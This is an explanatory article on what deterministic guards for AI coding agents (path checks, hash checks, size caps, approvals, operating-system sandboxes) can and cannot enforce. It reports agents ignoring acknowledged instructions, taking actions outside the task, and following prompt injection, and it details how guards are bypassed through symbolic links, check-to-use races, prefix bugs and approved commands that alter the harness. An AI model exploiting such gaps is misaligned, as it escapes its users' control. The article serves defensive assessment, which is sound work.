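# What deterministic sandboxes for AI agents do not protect against, and how to assess it

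## What path guards, hash checks and size caps do

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). Many agents write software on a developer's machine with the developer's privileges, so a wrong action can delete files or leak passwords. Developers restrict these agents partly with fixed rules in code, such as requiring a file to be inside a certain folder or an edit to stay under a certain length. Such a rule is called a deterministic guard because it always returns the same answer, allow or deny, for the same inputs. Each guard tests one property of the agent's request, and harm can still come through any property that no guard tests. Anyone assessing a set of guards therefore needs to know exactly which inputs each one uses.

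### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and a program around it, the harness, does the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The user starts the agent in a project folder and gives it a task, which the harness sends to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds.

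Harnesses give the model two ways to access files. The harness's own code runs the built-in file tools, which cover common operations such as reading, searching and editing. The shell tool accepts any command and passes it to the operating system. A built-in edit gives the harness the path and the new text before anything changes on disk, but a shell command gives it only a string, whose effect depends on programs and scripts that weren't written for the harness.

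A guard checks each tool call before it runs. If the guard denies the call, the harness leaves the files unchanged and returns an error message to the model, which may then try something else.

### The guards one by one

A path guard allows a file operation only if the path lies in a permitted place, usually the workspace, which is the folder where the agent may work. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code can, in Manual mode, write only to the folder where the user started it and to its subfolders, and the harness prompts the user before the file tools read anything outside. A path guard is good at catching edits in the wrong place. If the model confuses two projects or tries to tidy up a settings file in the user's home folder, the edit fails, whatever the model's reason for it.

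Hash checks detect whether a file has changed since the agent read it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns content of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits), and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. The harness records a file's fingerprint when the agent reads it and computes it again when the agent tries to edit the file. If the developer has changed the file in the meantime, the fingerprints differ, the guard denies the edit, and the agent has to read the file again before editing it.

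Claude Code has a similar but less strict check, which Anthropic has since relaxed. Up to version 2.1.208, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the harness rejected any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent read it. It now allows the edit if the text to be replaced still appears exactly and unambiguously in the current file, and if the harness can read the file without prompting the user. Newer models can also edit some files they have not read. The relaxed check still protects the passage being edited, but it no longer guarantees that the agent has seen the rest of the file in its current state. The harness does tell the model that the file has other changes.

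A size cap limits the length of an edit, an argument or an output, or the number of calls. It stops runaway output, such as an endless command log or pages of model-generated code in place of a short function. Claude Code passes a successful command's full output to the model if it is no longer than roughly 30,000 characters. Otherwise, the model gets a short preview of the beginning and the path of a file where it can read or search for more. The harness kills a command whose output exceeds 5 GB. Anthropic's sample request for its text editor tool sets a limit of 10,000 characters.

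Command filters and approvals apply to shell commands. A command filter matches the text of a command against patterns, then allows the command, denies it or refers it for approval. An approval is a decision that the command may run, made by a person, a standing rule ("always allow this one") or an automated reviewer. Approval is useful because the decision comes before the command has any effect. It is only partly deterministic because, although "every command needs approval" is a fixed rule, a person or reviewing model can give different answers to the same command on different days.

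### An example agent

Suppose a developer, Mira, runs an agent in the workspace `/home/mira/shop`, which holds the code of a small web shop. The agent has three tools: read file, edit file and run command. The harness applies four rules and blocks a call if any of them denies it.

| Rule | Read file | Edit file | Run command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path is inside the workspace | Applies | Applies | No path argument to test |
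| The file's SHA-256 hash equals that of the last read | Records the hash | Applies | Does not apply |
| No argument exceeds 10,000 characters | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Commands need approval | Does not apply | Does not apply | Mira decides |

Mira asks the agent to change the shop's tax rate from 19 to 20 percent. The model requests the contents of `prices.py`. The harness expands the path to `/home/mira/shop/prices.py`, confirms that it is inside the workspace, returns the file's contents and records their hash. The model then calls the edit tool with the path, the old text `TAX_RATE = 0.19` and the new text `TAX_RATE = 0.20`.

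The path passes as before. The harness hashes the file again and gets the recorded value, so the file has not changed since the read. The longest argument has 15 characters, below the 10,000-character cap. The approval rule allows the edit without a prompt because an edit is not a command. The harness then writes the file, which makes the recorded hash out of date, so any further edit to `prices.py` will need a fresh read.

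The model next issues the command `python -m pytest` to run the shop's tests. The approval rule does apply to this command, so the harness shows it to Mira. She approves it, the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. All four rules worked as designed, but their results would have been the same if the new text had been `TAX_RATE = 0.02`.

### Five published "hard boundaries"

Rules much like Mira's appear in a research system from April 2026. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and evaluates every call before it goes through. The monitor has four layers, and a denial from any layer is final. The bottom layer consists of five "hard boundaries", which apply regardless of what happened earlier in the session:

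- The monitor denies any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, as a defence against bulk theft of data.
- It denies file paths that match protected patterns, such as the folder that holds a user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines).
- It denies further calls to a tool after 100 calls in one session, to stop a runaway agent.
- It denies arguments that contain text in the format of a known credential, such as a cloud access key.
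- It records the SHA-256 hash of each tool's input schema, the formal description of the arguments that the tool takes, and denies later calls if the schema has changed.

These mechanisms are familiar, but Mira and Chinaei use some of them for different purposes. Mira's path guard denies access outside a permitted location, while Chinaei's blocks listed locations and passes everything else to the next layer. Mira uses a hash check to protect a file from an outdated edit, and Chinaei uses one to protect the agent from a tool whose provider quietly alters it after first use. Setting a size cap requires a judgement about what normal work needs. Chinaei sets much tighter caps elsewhere in the system, with 100 characters for free-text fields such as notes and comments and 50 for optional text fields. Since sessions can span hundreds of rounds, a limit of 100 calls per tool would probably interrupt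 some ordinary jobs too.

The evidence for the system is thin, as Chinaei acknowledges. The prototype has about 910 lines of enforcement code and takes under a millisecond per decision, so fixed rules of this kind need little computing time. But the evaluation consists of three hand-built attack scenarios, with no benchmark or leading model, and only one scenario involves a hard boundary. In that scenario, the path rule correctly blocks a protected file, but the agent learns from the refusal that the file exists and passes that on. The five boundaries don't stop this second step, which Chinaei built the higher layers to catch.

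### What six products ship

Zhong and colleagues compared six widely used harnesses on their default policies for built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and operating-system sandboxes. In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a virtual machine enforces limits on a running process. The table gives the results.

| Product | Built-in edits inside the project | Built-in access outside it | Default command rules | Operating-system sandbox |
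|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask for reads, deny writes | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Deny | 75 | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Deny | 122 | Opt-in |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside the sandbox. Half of the products let the agent edit anything in the project without a prompt, so Mira's harness is not unusually lax. The number of command rules is a poor measure of strength. Copilot's 122 rules take 5,600 lines of code and Codex's 120 take 4,700, which is a lot of code to test. Zhong and colleagues did not survey hash checks or size caps.

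Two rows no longer match the makers' documentation. In Claude Code, interactive sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. "Ask" is still accurate for manual mode, which remains the default for Enterprise customers, users with a developer key, those who reach the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, and scripts that run the agent without a person present. Explicit deny rules still block in every mode. In auto mode, the file tools now also read outside the working folder without a prompt.

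Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has changed mostly in its sandboxing mechanism. Zhong and colleagues list its Linux sandbox as Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the current default as bubblewrap, which builds a restricted view of the file system for a process, together with seccomp, which filters the process's requests to the kernel. By default, Codex can still edit freely inside the workspace. Zhong and colleagues' table lists edits outside it as denied, while OpenAI says Codex requests approval for them. Codex also keeps a few places inside the workspace read-only, including the folder that holds the project's version history, and recommends a fully read-only mode for folders without version history.

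The other four rows are as Zhong and colleagues reported them. Because the first two have changed, an assessor should check the defaults of the installed version rather than rely on any published table, including this one.

### Rules that the model cannot argue with

Sandboxes use fixed rules because instructing a model to stay in its folder works only some of the time. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found models that acknowledged an instruction and then did not follow it. In other cases, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text while compressing a long session, and a better model would not have helped. An agent can also read a file or web page containing text written to look like an order and follow it, which is called prompt injection.

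Training and classifiers reduce these failures but don't eliminate them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The classifier behind auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen. These figures, which are Anthropic's own, are good for defences of this type. A path guard, by contrast, denies the hundredth request to write to a forbidden path just as it denied the first, whatever the model has come to believe in between. Human approval doesn't fully make up for the model's lapses, since users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

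Chinaei also argues that a defence that relies on the judgement of the model under attack inherits that model's weaknesses. Fixed rules are also easier to examine, since a tester can run a rule on a thousand paths and know that it will give the same results tomorrow, including any errors.

### Harness checks and operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox is usually deterministic too. A check in the harness decides whether to allow a command before it starts, based on the command's text, whereas the operating system limits the process while it runs, along with every process it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* prefers operating-system controls mainly because the harness can neither observe nor stop what a subprocess does once control passes to it.

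According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a command inside Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, unless the user forbids particular folders. It can write to the working directory and, according to Anthropic's more recent description, to a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. An egress allowlist, which starts out empty, lists the network destinations that a sandboxed process may contact. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits no longer need permission.

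This type of sandbox does not replace the harness checks, because it covers different things. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the built-in file tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically on certain events) or local tool servers. To cover all of these, Anthropic advises users to run the entire agent inside a container or a similar wrapper. Sandboxes also vary in strength. Process sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine because it has its own kernel, although it takes longer to start and needs more upkeep.

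Mira's agent has only harness checks. When she approved `python -m pytest`, the harness checked the length of that string against a limit of 10,000 and recorded her answer. The tests then ran with all of her privileges. If a test had written to a file outside `/home/mira/shop`, no rule would have applied, because the path guard checks the arguments of the file tools and the test process does not use those tools. An operating-system sandbox that confined writes to the workspace would have blocked the write.

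## Stating what a guard promises and what it cannot promise

Whether a path guard has failed depends on what its maker claimed it would do. If Mira's approved test run writes a file outside the workspace, the guard has failed under the claim "the agent stays in its folder", but it has worked correctly under the claim "the edit tool writes only inside the folder", because the edit tool didn't write the file. An assessor therefore starts by writing down the claim in a form that a test could refute.

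### A template for promises

A testable promise names the asset, the operations it covers, the mistake or adversary in question, and the assumptions. A convenient form is "whatever [mistake or adversary] does through [operations], [asset] stays intact, provided that [assumptions]". Mira's four rules then become:

- **Path:** Whatever path the model puts into a read or edit call, by mistake or because of prompt injection, the file tools open nothing outside `/home/mira/shop`, provided that the harness and the operating system resolve the path to the same file and nothing changes the folders between the check and the access.
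- **Hash:** If Mira or another program changes a file after the agent's last read, the edit tool does not overwrite the change, provided that the harness recorded the hash of the same content it gave the model and that nothing changes the file between the check and the write.
- **Size:** However much text the model generates, no tool receives an argument longer than 10,000 characters, provided that the harness counts the characters in the form in which the tool receives them.
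- **Approval:** Whatever command the model requests, the harness starts it only if Mira agrees, provided that she saw the whole command and that the harness runs exactly what she saw.

For each sentence, a tester can describe in advance an observation that would refute it, such as an edit that erases Mira's own change or a command that starts without her consent. There is no such observation for "The harness keeps the project safe", because people can argue after any accident about whether it counts. Writing the sentences also exposes weak rules, such as the size limit, whose promise barely identifies an asset. Length is a proxy for the real concerns, a runaway edit or one too long to review, and ten edits of 9,000 characters each would still keep the promise. The stray file from the test run refutes none of the four promises, since the approval promise covers only the start of a command.

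Security researchers often state the adversary and their assumptions separately, as a threat model. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), a study of third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, assumes that OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the device are trustworthy. Its adversary is a developer whose malicious app has passed review and who has no access to the network or the servers. Readers can therefore tell which attacks the results cover.

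The assumptions need checking as much as the rule does. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out what any mechanism needs to watch a program and stop it before a violation. The mechanism must have enough control to stop the program, it must receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter it. Mira's harness can refuse any tool call, so it has enough control. It doesn't receive every relevant step, because commands bypass the file tools. It isn't protected from alteration either. If its code and settings are in Mira's home folder, the edit tool can't reach them, but an approved command can change them because it runs with her privileges. All four promises therefore also require that no approved command has changed the harness.

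### A model of one decision

Let *r* be a request and *s* the state that the guard reads when it decides. The guard is a function *g*(*r*, *s*) that returns allow or deny. If it returns allow, the harness carries out the request a moment later, in a state *s′*, with effect *e* = *E*(*r*, *s′*). Another function, *H*(*e*, *i*, *c*), gives whether the effect is harmful, where *i* is the user's intent and *c* is the context, meaning every other fact that bears on the outcome, such as who relies on a file. An ideal guard would deny a request exactly when *H*(*E*(*r*, *s′*), *i*, *c*) is harmful.

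A real guard's only inputs are *r* and *s*. An assessor can take "allow" to mean "harmless" only if the code computes *g*, *s′* matches *s* wherever it matters, *r* and *s* determine the effect, and the effect determines the harm regardless of *i* and *c*. Each condition can fail while the others hold, so there are four gaps.

| Gap | What fails | In Mira's harness | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
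| Changed state | *s′* differs from *s* | Her editor saves `prices.py` just after the hash check | Making check and write one indivisible step |
| Open effect | The form of *r* does not settle *e* | `python -m pytest` runs whatever the test files contain | Limits on the effects themselves |
| Missing facts | Harm depends on *i* or *c* | A tax rate of 0.02 passes just as 0.20 does | More inputs, a stricter rule, or a person who knows |
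| Faulty code | The code does not compute *g* | The harness stores hashes by file name without the folder, so two files share a record | Testing the code against the written promise |

Researchers have paid least attention to the facts a guard lacks. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the access-control papers among them addresses agents taking actions that are benign in kind but outside the task. The measured rate of such actions reached 17.1% under realistic prompting, but that is the top of a range and doesn't indicate the rate in a typical session. This failure involves no attacker. It goes uncaught because the user's task isn't among the guard's inputs. Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in writing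 the policy, so even code that computes *g* perfectly may enforce the wrong policy.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce agent safety, similarly reports that most existing systems verify the safety of single actions, but that none reliably connects this to the safety of the whole task at scale.

### Identical inputs, different harm

Improving the rule alone cannot close the missing-facts gap. Suppose situations A and B give the guard the same *r* and the same *s*, but the request is harmful in A and useful in B. Because *g* is a function, it returns the same decision in both. Allowing the request lets the harm through in A, and denying it blocks useful work in B.

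Mira keeps the shop in `/home/mira/shop` on two machines. One holds a demonstration copy with invented orders, and the other runs the live shop. Their `settings.ini` files are byte-for-byte identical and contain the line `keep_orders_days = 3650`. On each machine, a nightly job outside the workspace deletes orders older than that number of days. Mira asks the agent to keep the database small, and the agent changes 3650 to 30. This edit is sensible on the demonstration machine, but on the live machine the job deletes up to ten years of orders that night, including those she needs for her tax return.

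The path, old text, new text, file hash and argument lengths are the same on both machines. The approval rule doesn't apply to edits. All four rules must give the same result on both machines, and they allow the edit on both.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so neither a cleverer rule with the same inputs nor a random choice would help. A guard that allows the request with probability *p* errs with probability *p* in A and 1 − *p* in B, which always add up to 1. A language model or a person with only these inputs would face the same limit. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes between mechanisms that fail because they lack computing power and those that fail because they cannot observe the critical events. A more powerful mechanism might succeed in the first case, but in the second, no mechanism that observes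 the same events would do better.

Two remedies remain. One is to give the harness a new input, a marker that identifies the live machine, so it can deny edits to `settings.ini` there. Somebody would then have to keep the marker correct, and it wouldn't distinguish a live shop with backups from one without. The other is to deny the edit everywhere and let Mira make it by hand.

Counting errors is a poor way to choose between allowing and denying. Suppose one in twenty requests with these inputs would hit a live shop. Always allowing them is wrong 5% of the time, which is the lowest error rate any rule can reach on the same inputs, and always denying them is wrong 95% of the time. Suppose also that Mira loses two minutes to a wrongly blocked edit and forty hours to a wiped order history. Allowing would then lose her an average of 120 minutes per request (0.05 × 2,400) and denying would lose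 her 1.9 minutes (0.95 × 2), so denying is far better even though it is wrong nineteen times as often.

### Why no filter can predict every program

The open-effect gap has its own mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, concerns semantic properties of programs. A semantic property describes what a program does when it runs ("it deletes the orders file"), rather than how its text looks ("it contains the word *delete*"). If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

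The proof shows that any such procedure could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. No procedure can do this for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program deletes the orders file. For any program *p*, we can write a new program that first simulates *p*, without access to real files, and then deletes the orders file. The new program deletes the file if and only if *p* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

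The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes and is never wrong. A checker can still reject every unsafe program if it also rejects some safe ones, for instance by accepting only programs from a short list. Some questions about how a program runs are also decidable because they have a built-in limit. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of whether a program finishes within 100 steps. A checker can answer this by simulating 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. Real computers also have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through all their states, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

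Mira's harness never reads the test files, which is a more immediate limitation than the theorem. A filter that read them would catch more. The theorem only means that no series of such improvements can produce a complete filter.

Limiting effects avoids the problem because it doesn't require predicting what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues consider the policy that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which the machine starts. No procedure can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will obey, but a monitor can enforce the policy by stopping a program when it is about to write there. An operating-system sandbox works the same way. The drawback is that the monitor may stop the program when the job is half finished, and someone then has to undo the first half.

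### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider worked out the limits of this method. He treats a run as a sequence of steps, and a security policy as a condition on the set of runs that a system can produce. The monitor has a record only of the steps so far, with no information about future steps or other possible runs, and all it can do is stop the run. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run can be checked separately, a run that has broken the policy stays in breach however it continues, and every breach shows after finitely many steps. Policies of this kind are called safety properties, informally "nothing bad happens", and no monitor of this type can exactly enforce any other kind.

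Access control is a safety property, and so is Schneider's example rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor with two states can enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then blocks every send. But Schneider stresses that whoever writes the monitor has to identify every way of sending, including obscure ones. In Mira's harness, the command tool can start any program, so every command would have to count as a possible send. Since the agent reads `prices.py` before it does anything else, the rule would prevent it from ever running the tests.

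A guard that can only deny calls can't enforce a policy that every change to the tax rate eventually reaches all the files that contain the rate. After the first edit the shop is inconsistent, but the next edit could fix that, so no single edit makes the violation permanent. The guard can even leave the shop inconsistent if a cap on the number of calls stops the agent between the two edits.

Mira's harness returns an error and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. By Schneider's analysis, this milder response doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies. That class is somewhat smaller than the class of safety properties. For example, "Nobody waits longer than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop the clock. Another researcher added the requirement that a monitor must be able to compute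 its verdict, but Hamlen and colleagues later showed that even with this addition, Schneider's conditions give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. Limited memory restricts monitors further. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies this theory to agents, likens its finite-memory gate for tool calls to an older class of monitors that keep only a shallow history.

Secrecy is outside the class for a different reason, which is that information flow is not a property of a single run. Suppose the agent reads a file that holds a password and later writes the number 4 into a public report. This leaks information if 4 is the number of digits in the password, but not if the agent would have written 4 whatever the password was. The log of the run can be the same in both cases, because they differ in what the agent would have written if the password had been different.

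Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such conditions on whole sets of runs. They describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It is secure because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing some of its permitted runs, so that it always outputs the secret bit, makes it insecure. By contrast, removing runs from a system that satisfies a safety property can never make it violate that property.

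In practice, monitors that are said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule than the real policy, such as no sending after reading, so they block many harmless runs. Changing the answer to a request sometimes works better than refusing it. Hamlen and colleagues discuss a file whose existence is secret. The policy is that an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, but a tool that rewrites the program before it runs can, by making the directory listing omit the file. In Chinaei's test scenario, the refusal revealed that the file existed. A restricted view of the file system that omits the file avoids this because the agent gets no refusal.

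### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, modelled as edit automata. Such a monitor can report an action as done while holding it back, then release the whole sequence once it is valid. This lets it enforce every safety property it can compute, and also transactional policies, where a run is invalid in the middle and valid again at the end. In the tax rate example, the harness could stage the edits and write them together after the tests pass.

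Edit automata have limits too. If a program uses several resources and must eventually release each one, it can run forever without all of them being free at once. In that case, the monitor never emits the actions it has held back. Some actions can't be held back at all, such as Ligatti and colleagues' example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. Many shell commands are like this, since the agent has to see real output from a real server.

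Holding an action back also does not give the harness the facts it lacks. If the harness staged the edit to `settings.ini`, the tests would pass on both of Mira's machines, and the harness would then release the edit on both.

### Does free text defeat deterministic checking?

In ChatGPT, third-party apps share one conversation with the user and with each other, so text from one app can influence what the model does with another. Wang and colleagues sketch an ideal design in which each app has its own isolated context and a mediator checks whatever comes back from it, but they argue that even this design can't give a firm guarantee. When two Android apps exchange a structured message, the operating system can check its type, its fields and the sender's permissions against a fixed policy. Natural language has no such schema, and no fixed rule can separate a plain result from an instruction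 phrased as a result. Only a language model can judge the meaning, and it can be wrong. The text it inspects can also manipulate it, because data and instructions reach it in the same stream.

The central claim is correct and follows from the identical-inputs argument. A remark in a hotel listing that the user prefers a certain city may be true, or it may be a developer's attempt to steer later bookings, and the words can be the same in both cases. But this problem isn't specific to deterministic rules. Even a flawless language model that received only the text would have to make mistakes, because the text doesn't establish who wrote the remark or what the user wants.

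Some of the evidence Wang and colleagues cite also supports the opposite conclusion. They mention an experiment in which no known defence could reliably keep a language model from producing the word "purple". That is a good reason to distrust models as checkers, but a few lines of code that search the output for the word would block it every time.

Their argument applies to guards that have to judge the text. A guard can also restrict what the text can lead to without judging it, as Mira's path guard does. Wang and colleagues suggest restricting the format of returned data or making apps declare its purpose. If a hotel result may contain only a hotel from a fixed list, a price and a city code, a rule can check its form completely, but not whether the city is the right one.

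Other work from 2026 takes the same approach. In *ActGov* (2026), a deterministic monitor bases its verdict on a finite record of relevant facts drawn from the agent's unstructured history, not on the history itself. Any two histories that produce the same record get the same verdict, so the verdict depends on which facts go into the record. *Tether* (2026) illustrates how much the form of the request matters. One of its example policies forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a certain data file and has not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying, the policy can refer to those operations directly. If it has a general shell tool, each event is a command string, and the policy can only approximate the same intent. Mira's command tool therefore has much the same problem as the apps' prose, and replacing common commands with narrow tools would let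 her rules refer to specific operations.

More inputs also give an attacker more to tamper with. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that policies can make finer distinctions when they use relations and timing in the session record, but that they then depend on content an attacker can write into. The marker Mira's harness would use to identify the live machine can be tampered with too. If she keeps it in the workspace, the agent can change it with an ordinary edit. It belongs in a file that her account cannot write to, because approved commands run with her privileges.

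## Testing a path guard

Mira's path rule is meant to stop the file tools from opening anything outside `/home/mira/shop`. The guard receives a path as a string, and the operating system later resolves that string to a file. The rule works only if the guard and the operating system resolve the string to the same file, so testing a path guard mostly means looking for cases where they don't.

### From a string to a location

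A correct check first makes the path absolute. The model may send `prices.py`, which identifies a file only once the harness joins it to a folder. Without this step, the guard can't determine where a path containing `..` (the parent folder) leads. Joining the path to the wrong folder is a less obvious error. If the guard joins it to the workspace but the edit tool joins it to the folder where Mira started the harness, the guard approves one file and the tool opens another.

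The guard then resolves symbolic links. A symbolic link is a directory entry that holds the path of another file or folder, and the operating system follows it automatically. Suppose `/home/mira/shop/images` is a link to `/srv/media`. A guard that doesn't resolve links allows an edit to `/home/mira/shop/images/logo.svg` because the path begins with the authorised folder, but the edit changes a file in `/srv/media`. Anthropic also warns, in its 2026 account of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, that a guard must resolve a path before validating it, because otherwise a link inside an authorised folder can lead outside it.

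The guard should leave any `..` in place until this point. The operating system resolves `images/..` to `/srv`, the parent of the link's target, but a guard that cancels `images` and `..` as text gets `/home/mira/shop` instead. The guard also has to resolve the permitted root in the same way. If `/home` is itself a link to a second disk, every resolved path begins with that disk's location, and a guard that compares those paths with the unresolved root denies all of Mira's edits.

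Path resolution is hard to reproduce in one's own code. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this problem in Janus, a sandbox that intercepted a program's requests to the operating system and allowed or refused each one. Janus at first resolved file names itself and got some wrong. The correct result depended on whether a link at the end of the path should be followed and which folder was the top of the file system for that process. Some paths under Linux's `/proc/self` also mean something different for each process that uses them. The developers fixed this by calling the kernel's own resolution code on behalf of the monitored program, which also removed several hundred lines from Janus. Hand-written path handling in a harness therefore deserves extra tests.

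The third step compares the resolved path with the permitted root, one whole component at a time. If the root is `/home/mira/shop`, a plain prefix test allows `/home/mira/shop-old/prices.py` because the path begins with the same string. The guard denies the request because the component `shop-old` differs from `shop`. The prefix error can do harm without an attacker, since developers often keep an old copy of a project next to the current one and an agent can confuse the two.

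Rules that list forbidden places, like Chinaei's, need more tests at this step. Many Windows and macOS file systems ignore case, so the same folder can be spelled many ways. If a guard compares text exactly, an unusual spelling won't match a permitted root, and the guard will deny the request, which is only a nuisance. But if the guard uses a list of forbidden folders, it will let the request through because the spelling isn't on the list.

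### Opening the file that the guard checked

Even if the comparison is correct, the path may lead to a different file by the time it is opened. If the harness passes the path to the ordinary open function, the operating system resolves it again, and another process may have replaced a file or folder with a link since the check. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a case of the changed-state gap in the model of one decision. In Garfinkel's example, a program asks to write through a link that leads to a permitted file, and Janus allows it. A second program then redirects the link to a file that the policy makes read-only, and the operating system opens that file for writing.

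Resolving the path first doesn't cure this, because the resolved path is still a string and any folder in it can change before the open. Garfinkel goes through three plausible fixes and finds a hole in each:

- Forbidding the program to create links to restricted files leaves the links that already exist and those that other programs create.
- Forbidding it to create or rename any link overlooks whole folders, which it can still swap so that a different link appears under the same path.
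- Refusing to open links, with an option of the open call, covers only the last component of the path, and any folder before it may be a link.

The remedy is to use handles instead of the full path. A handle is the operating system's reference to a file or folder itself, whatever its name. The harness opens the workspace folder once and keeps its handle. It opens each further component of the path relative to the folder before it, refuses any step that would lead outside the workspace, and reads and writes only through the final file's handle. According to *Safe Path Handling*, a guide from the security company Snyk, the kernel guarantees that such a handle stays with the same file even if the path changes.

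Linux can walk the whole path in one call, `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The programming language Go has offered an equivalent, `os.Root`, since version 1.24, and The Go Blog introduced it with the warning that resolving links and then validating the result remains open to a race. An assessor who finds a handle-based call in the code still has to check which one it is. The older `openat` call also starts from a folder handle, but by default it accepts absolute paths and links that lead outside the folder, as a proposal for Go's new functions points out. Even with `os.Root`, changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps on Unix systems is still subject to a race, according to Go's documentation.

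The gap adds little risk to Mira's current harness. Only a process running alongside the agent, such as an approved command still working in the background, can exploit it. That process already has her privileges and could write to the outside file directly. An accident could happen if she switches to another version of the project during an edit and a folder becomes a link, but this would be rare.

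The gap becomes more serious if Mira runs commands in an operating-system sandbox but leaves the file tools outside it. A sandboxed process can't write to her home folder, but it can change links inside the workspace. The edit tool may then follow such a link and write to the home folder with its own wider access, unless it opens files safely. Mira therefore needs to retest the path guard whenever she moves commands into a sandbox.

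### Files that do not exist yet

A path guard can't resolve the path of a new file because the file doesn't exist yet. If the guard ignores the failure and allows the request, it hasn't checked where the file will go, and if it denies every such request, the agent can't create files at all. The correct rule is to resolve the nearest parent folder that exists, check that folder, and create the rest of the path beneath it. *Draw the Line* (2026), which describes the coding agent Acolyte, gives this rule as a way to prevent the creation of files under linked folders that lead out of the workspace.

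The rule applies only if nothing has the requested name. A link whose target is missing also fails to resolve, but writing to it can create the target wherever the link points. If resolution fails for any other reason, such as missing permission, the guard should deny the request. The harness should also create the file with an operating system option that returns an error if something with that name has appeared since the check.

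### Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, which run as separate programs called servers. Anthropic's reference Filesystem server offers file operations inside a set of allowed folders, so its main protection is a path guard. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in that guard (GitLab, *CVE-2025-53109*, 2025), and both became public in early July 2025.

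The first flaw was in how the server compared paths. According to *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, the server could allow access to unintended files if the start of their path matched an allowed directory. The agent could therefore reach a neighbouring folder whose name began with the name of an allowed one. Comparing whole path components prevents this kind of error.

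OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes the second flaw, in which links inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it, and rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10 ("high"). Cymulate traces the flaw to error handling that checked the link's parent folder instead of its real target, which let an attacker read or change system files and possibly run code. Checking the parent folder works for a file that doesn't exist yet, but an existing link can point outside that folder. The general fix is to check the real target and deny the request if the guard can't determine it.

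Upgrading fixes both flaws, but the databases disagree on which version is needed. OSV lists releases before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01 as affected, while GitLab lists those before 0.6.3 or 2025.7.1. Version 0.6.3 is therefore affected according to OSV but fixed according to GitLab. Release 2025.7.1 or later is fixed according to both.

These are easy mistakes to make. *Draw the Line* reports that Acolyte's first path guard also used string prefixes and didn't follow links. In 2003, Garfinkel noted several serious flaws in network services that had got path resolution wrong at the first attempt. Reading the code is not a reliable way to find such errors, and a test can expose one that every reader has missed. Experienced Unix programmers wrote a faulty check of network connections in Janus, and several other people looked over the code, but nobody noticed the fault until a rewrite several years later.

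### Shell commands and files with several names

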